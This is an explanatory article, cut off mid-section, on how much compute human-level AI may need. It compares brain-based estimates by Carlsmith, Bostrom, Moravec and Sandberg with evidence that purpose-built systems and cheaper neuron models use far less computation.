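# Algorithmic efficiency and brain-based hardware estimates for AI: how much less compute a purpose-built system may need than a brain simulation

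## What brain-based hardware estimates measure and why they may be too high

A brain-based hardware estimate is an estimate of the computing power a machine would need to do what a human brain does. AI forecasters have used such estimates for decades. The best-known forecasts of this kind came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who estimated the brain's computing power and projected the growth of computer speed to find when computers would match it. Both men knew that someone would also have to write the software, and they argued separately that this would happen.

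One objection to these forecasts is that the brain figure is too high. A machine can play chess or sort photographs without reproducing the neurons that people use for those tasks, and it may need far less computation as a result. If the same is true of thinking in general, the necessary hardware will arrive earlier than the charts predict, or already exists.

Most current discussion starts from an investigation by Joseph Carlsmith for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros) operations per second are enough to match the brain. He finds anything from 1e13 to 1e17 plausible and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 are needed. Published estimates vary much more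 widely, and AI Impacts' survey page *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists answers from 1e12 to 1e28. For comparison, a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to about 1e14 operations per second.

### Speeds and totals

The operations here are floating point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Run-time compute is the number of operations needed to use a finished system, per second or per output. Training compute is the total number used to produce the system, counted once.

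The brain estimate is a speed, in FLOP/s, while a training figure is a total amount, in FLOP, and people often confuse the two. Carlsmith's (2020) full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives figures for ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 1e10 FLOP per image and took about 1e19 FLOP to train. A machine running at the brain estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s would complete that training in 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours, so dividing the training figure by the brain figure gives a time in seconds, not a number of brains. The brain's speed can be compared directly with the speed the program needs in use, which at ten images a second is 1e11 FLOP/s, one ten-thousandth of the brain figure. Comparing a brain with a training run requires multiplying the brain's speed by a length of time, and which length to use is contested.

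The example also shows why a computer that could run a brain-like system might be far too weak to train one. Training ResNet-152 took a billion times as much compute as a single use of it. Carlsmith states that his figures cover only running such systems and do not imply that they will be built soon.

### Carlsmith's four methods

The mechanistic method, to which Carlsmith gives the most weight, estimates the compute needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and he estimates that each receives an electrical impulse (a spike) between 0.1 and 1 times a second. That makes 1e13 to 1e15 arriving spikes per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, the total is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He then budgets 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of about 1e11 neurons to determine whether it fires, which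 gives the same range, and learning fits under the same upper limit. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Carlsmith did not derive the ranges independently. He started with one FLOP per spike and checked how much a margin of 10 or 100 times would cover.

The functional method takes the compute a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith's visual cortex version starts with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that needs about 1e10 FLOP/s to process ten images a second. His middle case assumes that people use 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, for comparable work, and that fully matching human performance would take 100 times the classifier's compute. Scaling the resulting 1e12 FLOP/s up to the whole brain gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s. Other assumptions give anything from 1e13 to 3e17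 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith rightly calls these inputs "very made-up". The other version of the method, which Moravec used, starts from the retina.

The limit method uses physics to estimate an upper bound. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy cost for erasing a bit of information, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore perform at most about 7e21 standard FLOP/s. The true requirement could be higher, because the brain need not use operations that resemble FLOP, and in theory a computation can erase very few bits. Carlsmith still thinks it is unlikely to be higher, partly because several experts were confident that it isn't.

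The last method, the communication method, infers computing power from how fast the brain moves information. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's internal traffic with that of a V100 and found that the brain's was no better, which suggests 1e14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts used a measure of how quickly a machine follows links through a random network, converted it to FLOP/s using the ratio between the two in eight supercomputers, and got roughly 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith vetted neither estimate, and they differ by at least a factor of 100.

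### Enough versus necessary

All four methods help assess whether a given compute budget would be enough, but none finds the smallest budget that would be. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge over a river when the only example you know contains 100,000 bricks. You can be confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you have learned almost nothing from that one bridge about whether a cleverer design could use 20,000.

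One working design can show that a given amount of compute is sufficient, but showing that this amount is required means ruling out every design that uses less. This asymmetry affects Carlsmith's whole investigation. He finds the reasons to go below his range more persuasive than the reasons to go above it, but he notes that the asymmetry may be part of why.

The most important qualification comes from Christiano, who expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's method is close to the most efficient possible and uses most of the brain. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim. If it is true, brain-based estimates are close to the minimum compute needed, at least for those tasks.

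### The argument for a discount

Written out in steps, the case for lowering the estimates goes like this:

1. A brain-based estimate counts the operations needed to reproduce the work of neurons, or scales up from a part of the brain according to its share of the whole.
2. A forecaster needs another quantity, namely the operations that a machine needs to perform the same tasks.
3. A purpose-built system, meaning a program that performs a task without copying the neurons involved, may reach the same performance with fewer operations.
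4. For some tasks engineers have built such systems, and one can measure what they use.
5. Where the measured cost is lower, the brain-based figure was too high for that task.
6. If the same is true of all the tasks that make up a mind, the figure is too high for human-level AI.

Few people would dispute steps 1 to 3. Steps 4 and 5 are questions of measurement. Step 6 is the hard one, because Carlsmith's compute budget has to cover any cognitive task the brain can perform, so its size depends on the task that needs the most compute. Using a million times less compute for chess would not lower the budget if another task still needed the full amount.

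The savings in step 3 have three sources, and they do not carry over to a whole mind equally well.

One reason a machine may need less compute than a brain is that it can receive preprocessed input, which is information already in a usable form. A chess program receives the position as a list of pieces and squares, whereas a human player has to extract it from light falling on the eye. This saves some computation, but to cut the whole brain's total tenfold this way, nine tenths of its computation would have to be dispensable. Carlsmith considers a related idea, that one might leave out the cerebellum, which holds about 80% of the brain's neurons. A few people lack a cerebellum, in some reported cases with only mild effects on their intelligence. He doubts that omissions of this sort would save a factor of ten, because the cerebellum makes up only about 10% of the brain's mass and uses less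 than 10% of its energy, and tasks such as neurosurgery or calligraphy probably depend on it.

Brain-based estimates may also be too high because simpler functions could replace groups of neurons. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested replacing modules of 1,000 neurons with functions that behave the same way but need less computation, which could bring his synapse-based count down from 1e17 operations per second to Moravec's 1e14. The idea has some biological support in work by Wärnberg and Kumar, cited by Carlsmith, which suggests that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. Carlsmith also tries the neuron-counting approach on a machine whose real capacity is known, the V100 chip. It has about 2e10 transistors and ticks about 1e9 times a second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per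 tick gives an estimate of 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 1e14 FLOP/s the chip delivers.

That example shows that counting parts can go badly wrong, but not how wrong it goes for brains, and Carlsmith warns that counting parts in a poorly understood system could just as easily lead to an undercount. Bostrom's own caveat is a bigger problem for forecasters. Unless engineers can build the simplified modules without first building a whole artificial brain, the saving becomes available only after human-level AI exists.

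The remaining source of efficiency is algorithms that the brain does not use. The brain had to fit in a skull, run on little energy, be encoded in a genome, and be built from slow, unreliable cells, and evolution could never start again from scratch. Human designers face few of these constraints. But evolution would also have favored any efficient physical shortcut within reach. An analog circuit can add two numbers by joining two currents in a wire, and the brain's chemistry may include many similar shortcuts that a digital machine needs a lot of compute to imitate. On such tasks, a purpose-built digital system could need more compute than a brain-based estimate suggests.

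### Better methods, cheaper chips, bigger budgets

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It can also be measured by how much more capability a method gets from the same compute, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines this gain for training as f(C), where an old method uses compute C and a new one matches its performance with C divided by f(C). For example, a new method that needs 1e18 FLOP where the old one needed 1e19 has a gain of 10.

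The C in the brackets matters because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A single number for such a scale-dependent gain means little unless the scale is given too. A gain in training compute also doesn't automatically apply to run-time compute, which is what the brain-based estimates measure.

Hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, is a separate quantity. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) links money to performance in two steps. Money i buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), where f_h represents the hardware, and that budget yields performance p = f_a(b), where f_a represents the algorithm. Gains in hardware and algorithms therefore multiply. If chips give four times the operations per dollar and a new method needs a tenth of the operations, the cost falls fortyfold.

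Their figures for image recognition allow a rough check. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, at least a 200-fold drop. Over that period, hardware price-performance doubled about every two years, a factor of 4, and the compute required halved every nine months, a factor of about 40. Together these give a factor of 160, which is close to the observed drop given how coarse the inputs are. Most of the improvement came from software.

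The gains from more compute and better algorithms add in logarithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses this to estimate algorithmic progress by converting the growth in capability into the growth in compute that would have produced it, then subtracting the actual growth in compute. The result is unreliable because it includes any errors in the other quantities, and *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of the yearly gain ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold. Some algorithmic gains also depend on scale, so multiplying the two gains is an approximation that works best over modest ranges. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability would eventually stall if compute stopped growing.

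Spending is a third factor, separate from better chips and better methods, and a fall in spending can cancel progress in the other two. Moravec, in a passage that Bostrom quotes, observed that AI researchers were stuck for decades with machines of about one million instructions per second because their budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper. They had $10,000,000 supercomputers in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Since 2010, spending has grown instead. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, or 16-fold in two years, while price-performance only doubled in that time. The remaining factor of eight came mostly from larger budgets. Spending is also limited by the supply of chips, which is why Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* treats chip production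 as its own source of progress, with a limit separate from those on software and chip technology.

### When FLOP/s is not the bottleneck

Computers are often limited by memory rather than by operations per second, which the discussion so far has treated as the scarce resource. A processor sits idle if it cannot store the data it needs or fetch them quickly enough, whatever its rated speed. Carlsmith deliberately assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy, and therefore warns against using his figures to judge which actual computers could match a brain. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, storing the strengths of all the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which he did not have, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

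The discount argument makes this worse, since a method that needs fewer operations may not need less memory. Bostrom noted that computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and at that ratio a neuron-by-neuron simulation would be limited by speed before memory. He estimated that cutting the operations a thousandfold would make memory the tighter limit, with the speed requirement perhaps ten times below the memory requirement. He expected the same simplification to reduce memory by at least a factor of ten, which would roughly balance the two, but this was a guess because nobody had built the simplified modules.

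## The cost of simulating nerve cells directly

Bostrom's 1997 synapse count is a simple version of the mechanistic method. He took 1e11 neurons with about 5e3 synapses each, or 5e14 synapses in total. He assumed that each synapse transmits about 100 signals per second, with about 5 bits in each signal, which gives 5e16 signals, or 2.5e17 bits, per second. He reports this as 1e17 operations per second, counting one operation per bit and rounding down.

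The weakest input is the firing rate. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) cites energy budgets for the rodent cortex that use an average of 4 spikes a second. Using 4 instead of 100 lowers Bostrom's product to 1e16, and using Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 lowers it to between 2.5e14 and 2.5e15. Bostrom wrote that the true value could not be much higher than 1e17 but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. He also considered the objection that a neuron's response depends on the exact timing of its inputs, and that tracking time in steps of 1 millisecond instead of 10 would multiply the count by ten. He did not raise his estimate because he thought his other inputs were already too high.

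Other people have done the same multiplication with different inputs. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists past estimates including Kurzweil's 2e16 (1,000 connections per neuron, 200 calculations a second per connection) and Malickas's range of 1e15 to 1e18. The rough agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right, because these estimates, like Carlsmith's, all assume about one operation per signal. A real neuron is a branching cell full of chemistry, and the compute needed to simulate it depends almost entirely on how much of that chemistry the programmer includes.

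### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a 2007 workshop in Oxford on whole brain emulation, the project of scanning a brain and running a model of it that behaves like the original. They sorted possible models into eleven levels, each tracking more of the brain's physical state than the one before. Five of them show how steeply the cost rises:

| Level | What the model tracks | Items to update | FLOP/s for a human brain |
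|---|---|---|---|
| Population network | average activity of groups of neurons | 1e13 connections | 1e15 |
| Spiking network | adds when each neuron fires and the changing state of its synapses | 1e15 connections | 1e18 |
| Electrophysiology | adds ion channels, currents and voltages along the branches of each cell | 1e16 variables | 1e22 |
| Metabolome | adds concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 1e18 concentrations | 1e25 |
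| Single molecules | adds the position of every molecule | 1e25 molecules | 1e43 |

A spiking model treats each neuron as a single point. An electrophysiological model needs much more compute because it divides the neuron's branches into compartments, each short enough to have roughly one voltage, and computes the currents flowing between them. Sandberg and Bostrom allow about 10,000 compartments per neuron, or 1e15 in all, with ten variables in each. For the metabolome, they allow ten times as many compartments, with 100 chemicals in each. At 1,000 FLOP per chemical per step and 10,000 steps a second, simulating the metabolome takes 1e25 FLOP/s.

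Of the three figures, only the metabolome one follows exactly from its inputs. The spiking row lists 1e15 connections, 10 FLOP each and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to 1e19, ten times the printed figure. The electrophysiology row gives 1e22 or 1e23, depending on which of its two time steps one uses. An appendix entry for neurons of 10,000 compartments each gives only 1.2e18 FLOP/s because it treats the FLOP needed per millisecond as the FLOP needed per second. The corrected figure is 1.2e21. Sandberg and Bostrom call their inputs "quite debatable", and it is reasonable to treat every row as uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction.

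In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that the necessary level of detail lay somewhere from the spiking network to the metabolome. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that an early emulation might need parts of even deeper levels, where the model tracks the states and locations of protein complexes. The compute requirements within the consensus range differ by a factor of up to ten million, so estimates of how much less compute a purpose-built system needs depend heavily on the level of simulation used for comparison. A machine that could think on 1e15 FLOP/s would need 1,000 times less compute than a spiking network simulation and ten billion times less than a metabolome simulation.

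### Cheaper equations for the same cell

Programmers can also choose among several sets of equations for the same piece of membrane. The standard detailed set, which Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952, describes how sodium and potassium channels open and close as the voltage changes. The simplest in common use, the integrate-and-fire model, adds up incoming current, subtracts a leak, and produces a spike and resets when the total crosses a threshold.

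Izhikevich compared eleven neuron models in 2004, and Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce his results. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations take about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time and reproduce 19 of the biological features he listed. The integrate-and-fire model needs 5 FLOP and reproduces 3. Izhikevich's own model, which he derived from the Hodgkin-Huxley equations by keeping the geometry of their solutions and discarding the biophysics, needs 13 FLOP and reproduces 21. Simulating 1e11 neurons with these models would take 1.2e17, 5e14 and 1.3e15 FLOP/s respectively, ignoring synapses and branches.

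On these numbers, Izhikevich's model cut the compute by a factor of about 90 without losing anything he measured. The saving shrinks when the simulation requires high accuracy or small time steps. Zanichelli and colleagues cite later work by Skocik and Long, who found that his model can then need hundreds or thousands of FLOP per millisecond. Researchers still disagree about which neuron model needs the least compute at a fixed accuracy, because they use different benchmarks and measures of error.

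A larger saving comes from doing nothing when nothing happens. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula for the cost of one simulated second in a program that advances in fixed time steps:

cost = c_U × N / dt + c_P × F × N × p

N is the number of neurons, dt is the time step in seconds, F is the number of times a neuron fires each second, and p is the number of synapses per neuron. The constants c_U and c_P are the amounts of computation needed to update one neuron and to deliver one spike. With a step of 0.1 milliseconds, one spike a second and 10,000 synapses, each neuron requires 10,000 updates and 10,000 deliveries a second. A program that instead updates every synapse at every step performs 100 million synapse updates per neuron each second, 10,000 times the number of spike deliveries.

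Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that processing synapses only when a spike arrives lowers total compute by several orders of magnitude, even if the neurons are still updated in fixed time steps. They also warn that the advantage shrinks in dense networks with high firing rates, and that most simulation software does not yet support the technique. This saving matters for the discount argument because it does not require changing the brain's design, so some of the gap between a naive brain simulation and a purpose-built system is due to inefficient simulation code.

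### What large simulations have cost

One early simulation in the roadmap's survey modeled 16 Purkinje cells, large neurons of the cerebellum, with 4,500 compartments each and input from 244,000 smaller cells. A 128-processor Cray supercomputer took two and a half hours to simulate two seconds of activity, which is 4,500 times slower than real time.

In the most detailed large run so far, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues simulated the whole cortex of a mouse in 2025, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses (paper cited in University of Electro-Communications, 2025). They used many compartments per neuron, which puts the model at the electrophysiology level. The simulation ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes that can do more than 4e17 calculations a second, according to Health Tech World's *Massive virtual brain allows researchers to study disease like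 never before*. One second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute (*Simulation of How Brain Works*, 2025).

The machine simulated about an eighth of a mouse's neurons at 1/32 of real speed, although Bostrom's estimate implies that a machine this fast could simulate a human brain in real time with capacity to spare.

These figures give a rough estimate of compute per neuron. If the program had the whole machine for the 32 seconds it took to simulate one second, it had up to 1.3e19 operations available for each simulated second, or about 1.4e12 per neuron. At that rate, 1e11 neurons would need 1.4e23 FLOP/s, equal to about 350,000 Fugakus and roughly ten times the roadmap's figure for electrophysiology. Scaling by synapses instead, from 26 billion to Bostrom's 5e14, gives 2.5e23 FLOP/s. Both results count all the operations the machine could have performed. The simulation certainly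 needed fewer, because processors in such programs spend much of their time waiting for data.

It is hard to say how much less, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s, using models that range from a single point to five compartments. The whole mouse brain would then need about 1e14 FLOP/s, which a single modern graphics chip can deliver. The Fugaku run's figure per neuron is more than 100,000 times higher. Some of that gap comes from the extra detail in the Fugaku model and some from idle hardware, but nobody has published the breakdown. The simulation would not fit in one chip's memory, however, because the models need 1 to 2 terabytes and the largest chip that Zanichelli and colleagues mention holds 288 gigabytes.

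Researchers have also run human-scale simulations with much simpler neurons. *Simulation and Assimilation of the Digital Human Brain* (Lu et al., 2024) describes one that used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate up to 86 billion neurons and about 48 trillion synapses, perhaps a tenth as many synapses as a human brain has. The network's activity correlated well with scans of a resting human brain, but the match is less impressive because the researchers had tuned the model's parameters to data of that kind. The model also responded to input in a visual task.

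Neither project produced anything like an animal's behaviour. The published Fugaku run shows the cortex in its resting state, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, so there was no task on which to compare it with a mouse. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, called it "a technical milestone" in GEN's *Brain simulation*, which seems accurate. Simulations of much smaller nervous systems do reproduce some behaviour. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, move a simulated body in realistic ways, and models of the fruit fly's brain correctly predict which circuits control feeding and grooming. But even for the fly, nobody has yet run a full model in which all the neurons show their normal background activity.

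The compute used in these large runs therefore reflects how much detail they simulated. We can't determine from it how much a working brain simulation would need, because none of the large simulations functions like a brain.

### Two ways to imitate one neuron

Another approach imitates only the cell's output, not its internal parts. Researchers simulate one neuron in great detail, record which inputs produce which spikes, and train an artificial neural network to predict the spikes from the inputs. Two groups have done this for the same cell and got very different results for how complex it appears to be.

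Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, used a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, one of the largest neurons in the cortex. They fed it random spikes at more than a thousand synapses and recorded its output every millisecond. They then trained temporal convolutional networks on the recordings. Such a network slides filters along the recent inputs and passes the results through further layers of filters, the last of which gives the probability of a spike in the next millisecond.

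The network needed five to eight layers for a good fit. The main version had seven layers, with 128 channels in each, and millions of adjustable parameters. It scored 0.991 at predicting spikes, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The score is the probability that the network assigns a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen millisecond without one.

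The group also found that most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the surrounding membrane is already active and so let neighbouring synapses reinforce one another. When they removed these receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

Spieler and colleagues (2024), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the several million parameters a deep network needs to model one neuron reflect the limits of convolutional networks more than the complexity of the neuron. A convolutional network has no memory of its own, so it must reprocess a long stretch of past input at every step and learn separate weights for each moment in it. A neuron retains traces of past input as a voltage or a chemical concentration that fades over time.

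They built that property into their design. Each synapse leaves a trace that decays. A small network with one hidden layer combines these traces with the neuron's current memory and updates a set of memory units, which fade at different speeds. The model reads its output from these units. In the most efficient version, the program first adds up the signals from synapses on the same branch. On the data from Beniaguev and colleagues, this model matched the accuracy of the deep network with fewer than 10,000 parameters.

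Converting both to a whole brain requires one assumption, that each parameter costs a multiplication and an addition every millisecond. Take 10 million parameters for the convolutional network:

- 1e7 parameters × 2 FLOP × 1,000 steps a second = 2e10 FLOP/s per neuron
- times 1e11 neurons = 2e21 FLOP/s

For the leaky memory model, take the upper limit of 10,000:

- 1e4 parameters × 2 FLOP × 1,000 steps a second = 2e7 FLOP/s per neuron
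- times 1e11 neurons = 2e18 FLOP/s

The two estimates for the brain differ by a factor of 1,000, even though the cell, the data and the accuracy are the same. The first is 20,000 times the top of Bostrom's rounded count, and the second is 20 times it. Both are probably too high, since most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum and are far smaller than a pyramidal cell. Counting only the fifth of neurons outside the cerebellum would divide each estimate by about five.

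This is the clearest evidence so far for the discount argument, because the two groups' work differed only in method. The first network showed only that its size was sufficient, and within three years another group had found one a thousand times smaller.

### From one cell's output to a brain's behaviour

Neither fit shows that a brain built from such parts would work. Both groups imitated a computer model of a neuron, so any error in that model carries over to the copy. A high accuracy score can also hide many false spikes. Suppose a neuron fires once a second, so that one millisecond in a thousand contains a spike. A predictor that wrongly expects a spike in 1% of the silent milliseconds would produce about ten false spikes for each real one, and a score of 0.99 does not by itself rule this out. False spikes that are harmless in the test would become inputs to other neurons in a network.

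Nobody has tested whether such errors would matter in a large network of fitted neurons, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating single neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances can sometimes affect behaviour. But living brains function despite being noisy, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model with errors smaller than this natural noise would be practically indistinguishable from the original.

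Learning is a bigger omission. The fitted networks describe a cell whose synapses never change, and the models behind Zanichelli and colleagues' hardware estimates cannot form new memories either. Sandberg and Bostrom compare a brain emulation without synaptic change to a severely confused person with amnesia. If a simulation had to track all of the roughly 200 chemicals involved in changing a synapse's strength, the compute needed would rise toward the metabolome figure of 1e25. Sandberg and Bostrom think that much of this chemistry may be redundant and that a handful of variables per synapse would cover most of what experimenters observe, but they had no firm estimate.

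All of these doubts depend on whether the brain has scale separation, meaning that small-scale details average out and a model of the large scale can ignore them. Computers have this property, so one can predict what a program will do from its bits without simulating the currents in the chip. In a turbulent fluid, the small scale keeps affecting the large one, so a model cannot safely leave anything out. Emulating a brain with a reasonable amount of computation requires scale separation somewhere above the level of molecules, and Sandberg and Bostrom list this as an assumption.

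Forecasts based on these fits could also be too high, because intelligence may need far less than a perfect copy of a neuron's output. Bostrom pointed out that neuroscientists can use unlimited computation on a single cell because they want to know how it works. He bet that simple standard elements could replace neurons and that an intelligent network could run on a wide variety of them. If he was right, even the less compute-intensive of the two fits uses computation on accuracy that has no effect on thought. The fits can't test this, because they are designed to reproduce every spike of the original neuron.

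Researchers could test how much detail is needed by simulating one well-measured brain at several levels of detail and finding the coarsest that still behaves correctly. They lack measurements more than hardware. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the work by Zanichelli and colleagues, names experimental data as the main barrier, since nobody has recorded any animal's full brain at the level of single cells. It estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly, would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and take less than a decade. One of the main reasons it gives for doing so is to learn which structures are essential.

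## The retina and the estimate of 100 trillion operations per second

Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from what a piece of neural tissue does, which avoided the problem of simulating neurons. He chose the retina because some of the robot vision programs he had spent years writing did a similar job. He estimated how much computing such programs would need to keep up with a human retina, multiplied by the size of the brain relative to the retina, and got 100 trillion (1e14) operations per second.

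Bostrom used this figure as the lower end of his range for human-level AI and his synapse-based estimate of 1e17 operations per second as the upper end. He thought the thousandfold gap came from redundancy in the brain, which a well-designed machine could do without.

### What the retina does

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, describes it as having about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Light-sensitive cells pass signals on to bipolar cells, while horizontal and amacrine cells carry signals sideways between neighbouring pathways. About a million ganglion cells collect the results, and their fibres form the optic nerve. According to *Unraveling neural coding of dynamic natural visual scenes*, the retina takes in roughly 100 megabytes of visual data a second and sends about 1 megabyte a second to the brain.

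A typical ganglion cell compares the light at the centre of a small patch of the image with the light around it. Under even lighting the two roughly cancel, but an edge crossing the patch changes how often the cell fires. A program can do the same by computing a weighted sum of the pixels, with positive weights for the central pixels and negative weights for the surrounding ones. Some cells respond to changes over time instead, which lets them detect motion.

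Neuroscientists have found many other functions. Carlsmith notes that some ganglion cells compensate for the eye's delay by anticipating where a moving object will be, and that some cells fire when an expected flash in a regular series fails to appear. The retina also adjusts to light levels that vary by about nine orders of magnitude over a day, and it helps suppress vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. *Neural Ganglion Sensors* (2025) reports roughly 20 types of ganglion cell, which process different features of the image in parallel.

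### Moravec's calculation

Moravec counted only edges and motion:

1. Each of the 1e6 ganglion cells reports one edge or motion detection for its own patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, so a full image takes 1e8 instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 1e9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
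4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth 1e14 instructions per second.

The figure of 100 instructions comes from Moravec's own experience. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, expected it to be accurate. The rate of ten images a second is less certain. People stop seeing separate images at about that rate, but Moravec acknowledged that they can still notice flicker up to about 50 flashes a second.

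The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made a similar estimate but assumed a faster detection rate. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) assumed 100 additions per detection and 100 detections a second, which gives 1e10 operations per second for the retina, ten times Moravec's figure. He then multiplied by 100 to 10,000, to allow for 1e10 to 1e12 neurons in the brain, and got 1e12 to 1e14 operations per second. His upper end matches Moravec's total only because his lower scaling factor offsets his higher retina figure.

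Simulating the cells themselves takes far more computation. John Stevens wrote in *Byte* in 1985 that simulating 10 milliseconds of the complete processing of one retinal nerve cell would require solving about 500 equations 100 times, which would take a Cray supercomputer at least several minutes. A Physics Forums thread, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, quotes the passage. Even at three minutes, the simulation of just one of the retina's millions of cells would run 18,000 times slower than real time.

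### How much bigger is a brain than a retina?

Step 4 contributes five of the fourteen orders of magnitude in Moravec's estimate and has the least support of any step. Bostrom describes the method as estimating the computing power of an average neuron in the known tissue and multiplying by the number of neurons in the brain. With Moravec's inputs, that method gives 1e12 operations per second, not 1e14. The retina's 1e9 operations per second divided among 1e8 neurons is 10 per neuron, and multiplying by the brain's 1e11 neurons gives 1e12.

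Moravec's number was 100 times higher because he scaled by volume, which in effect allowed each neuron in the brain 1,000 operations per second, against 10 for each neuron in the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls estimating 1e12 in the 1970s by counting switching operations, then 1e13 in the 1980s by scaling up from the retina by neuron count. In the 1990s he kept the same estimate for the retina but switched to scaling by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 1e14.

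Carlsmith lists the other ratios one could use. Applied to Moravec's 1e9, they give these results:

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 |
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 |

Moravec's 1e14 is at the top of the range in the row for mass or volume. That range is wide because estimates of the retina's size differ. A later version of his argument, quoted in Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*, compares a 1,500-gram brain with 0.02 grams of processing circuitry in the retina. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose figures Carlsmith cites, estimated from the retina's area and thickness that it weighs 0.4 grams. With that weight, Moravec's method gives about 4e12 operations per second.

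Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the retina and the brain differ in structure and constraints, and he preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so a neuron count understates the computation in the rest of the brain. Synapse counts support Moravec's view. Sarpeshkar lists about 1e9 synapses in the retina, or 10 per neuron, while Bostrom's figure for the brain is 5,000 per neuron. If a neuron's computation depends on how many inputs it combines, it is reasonable to assume that a brain neuron does 100 times as much as a retinal one, and that may be too low. But Carlsmith was unsure where the retinal synapse count came from.

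All of these ratios assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per unit as the retina. Moravec says in *Ripples and Puddles* that most of the brain remains mysterious, but that its neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system. The retina probably learns less than the cortex, has fewer connections, and sends signals mostly in one direction, whereas cortical circuits are full of loops. Any of these differences could mean that the cortex needs more computation per neuron. Moravec thought evolution might instead have packed more computation into the retina than into average tissue, because vision is so important. Several retina experts Carlsmith spoke to were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

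The retina may also be unusual because its output has to fit through the optic nerve. Lindsey, Ganguli and Deny (2018), in *Identifying the constraints and redundancies shaping the retinal code*, trained artificial networks to classify objects in photographs and varied the number of neurons in the early layers. With many more neurons than pixels, those layers learned to respond to edges at particular angles. With only a few neurons, which mimicked the limit imposed by an optic nerve, they learned the centre-and-surround pattern of real ganglion cells. So the operation that Moravec counted may be a solution to the optic nerve's limited capacity, a constraint that most of the brain does not share.

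### Redundancy and thousand-neuron modules

Bostrom was referring to the redundancy of using a large pool of noisy neurons to carry a single signal, which a digital computer can store once. The synapse count includes every neuron in the pool, while Moravec's count includes only the result.

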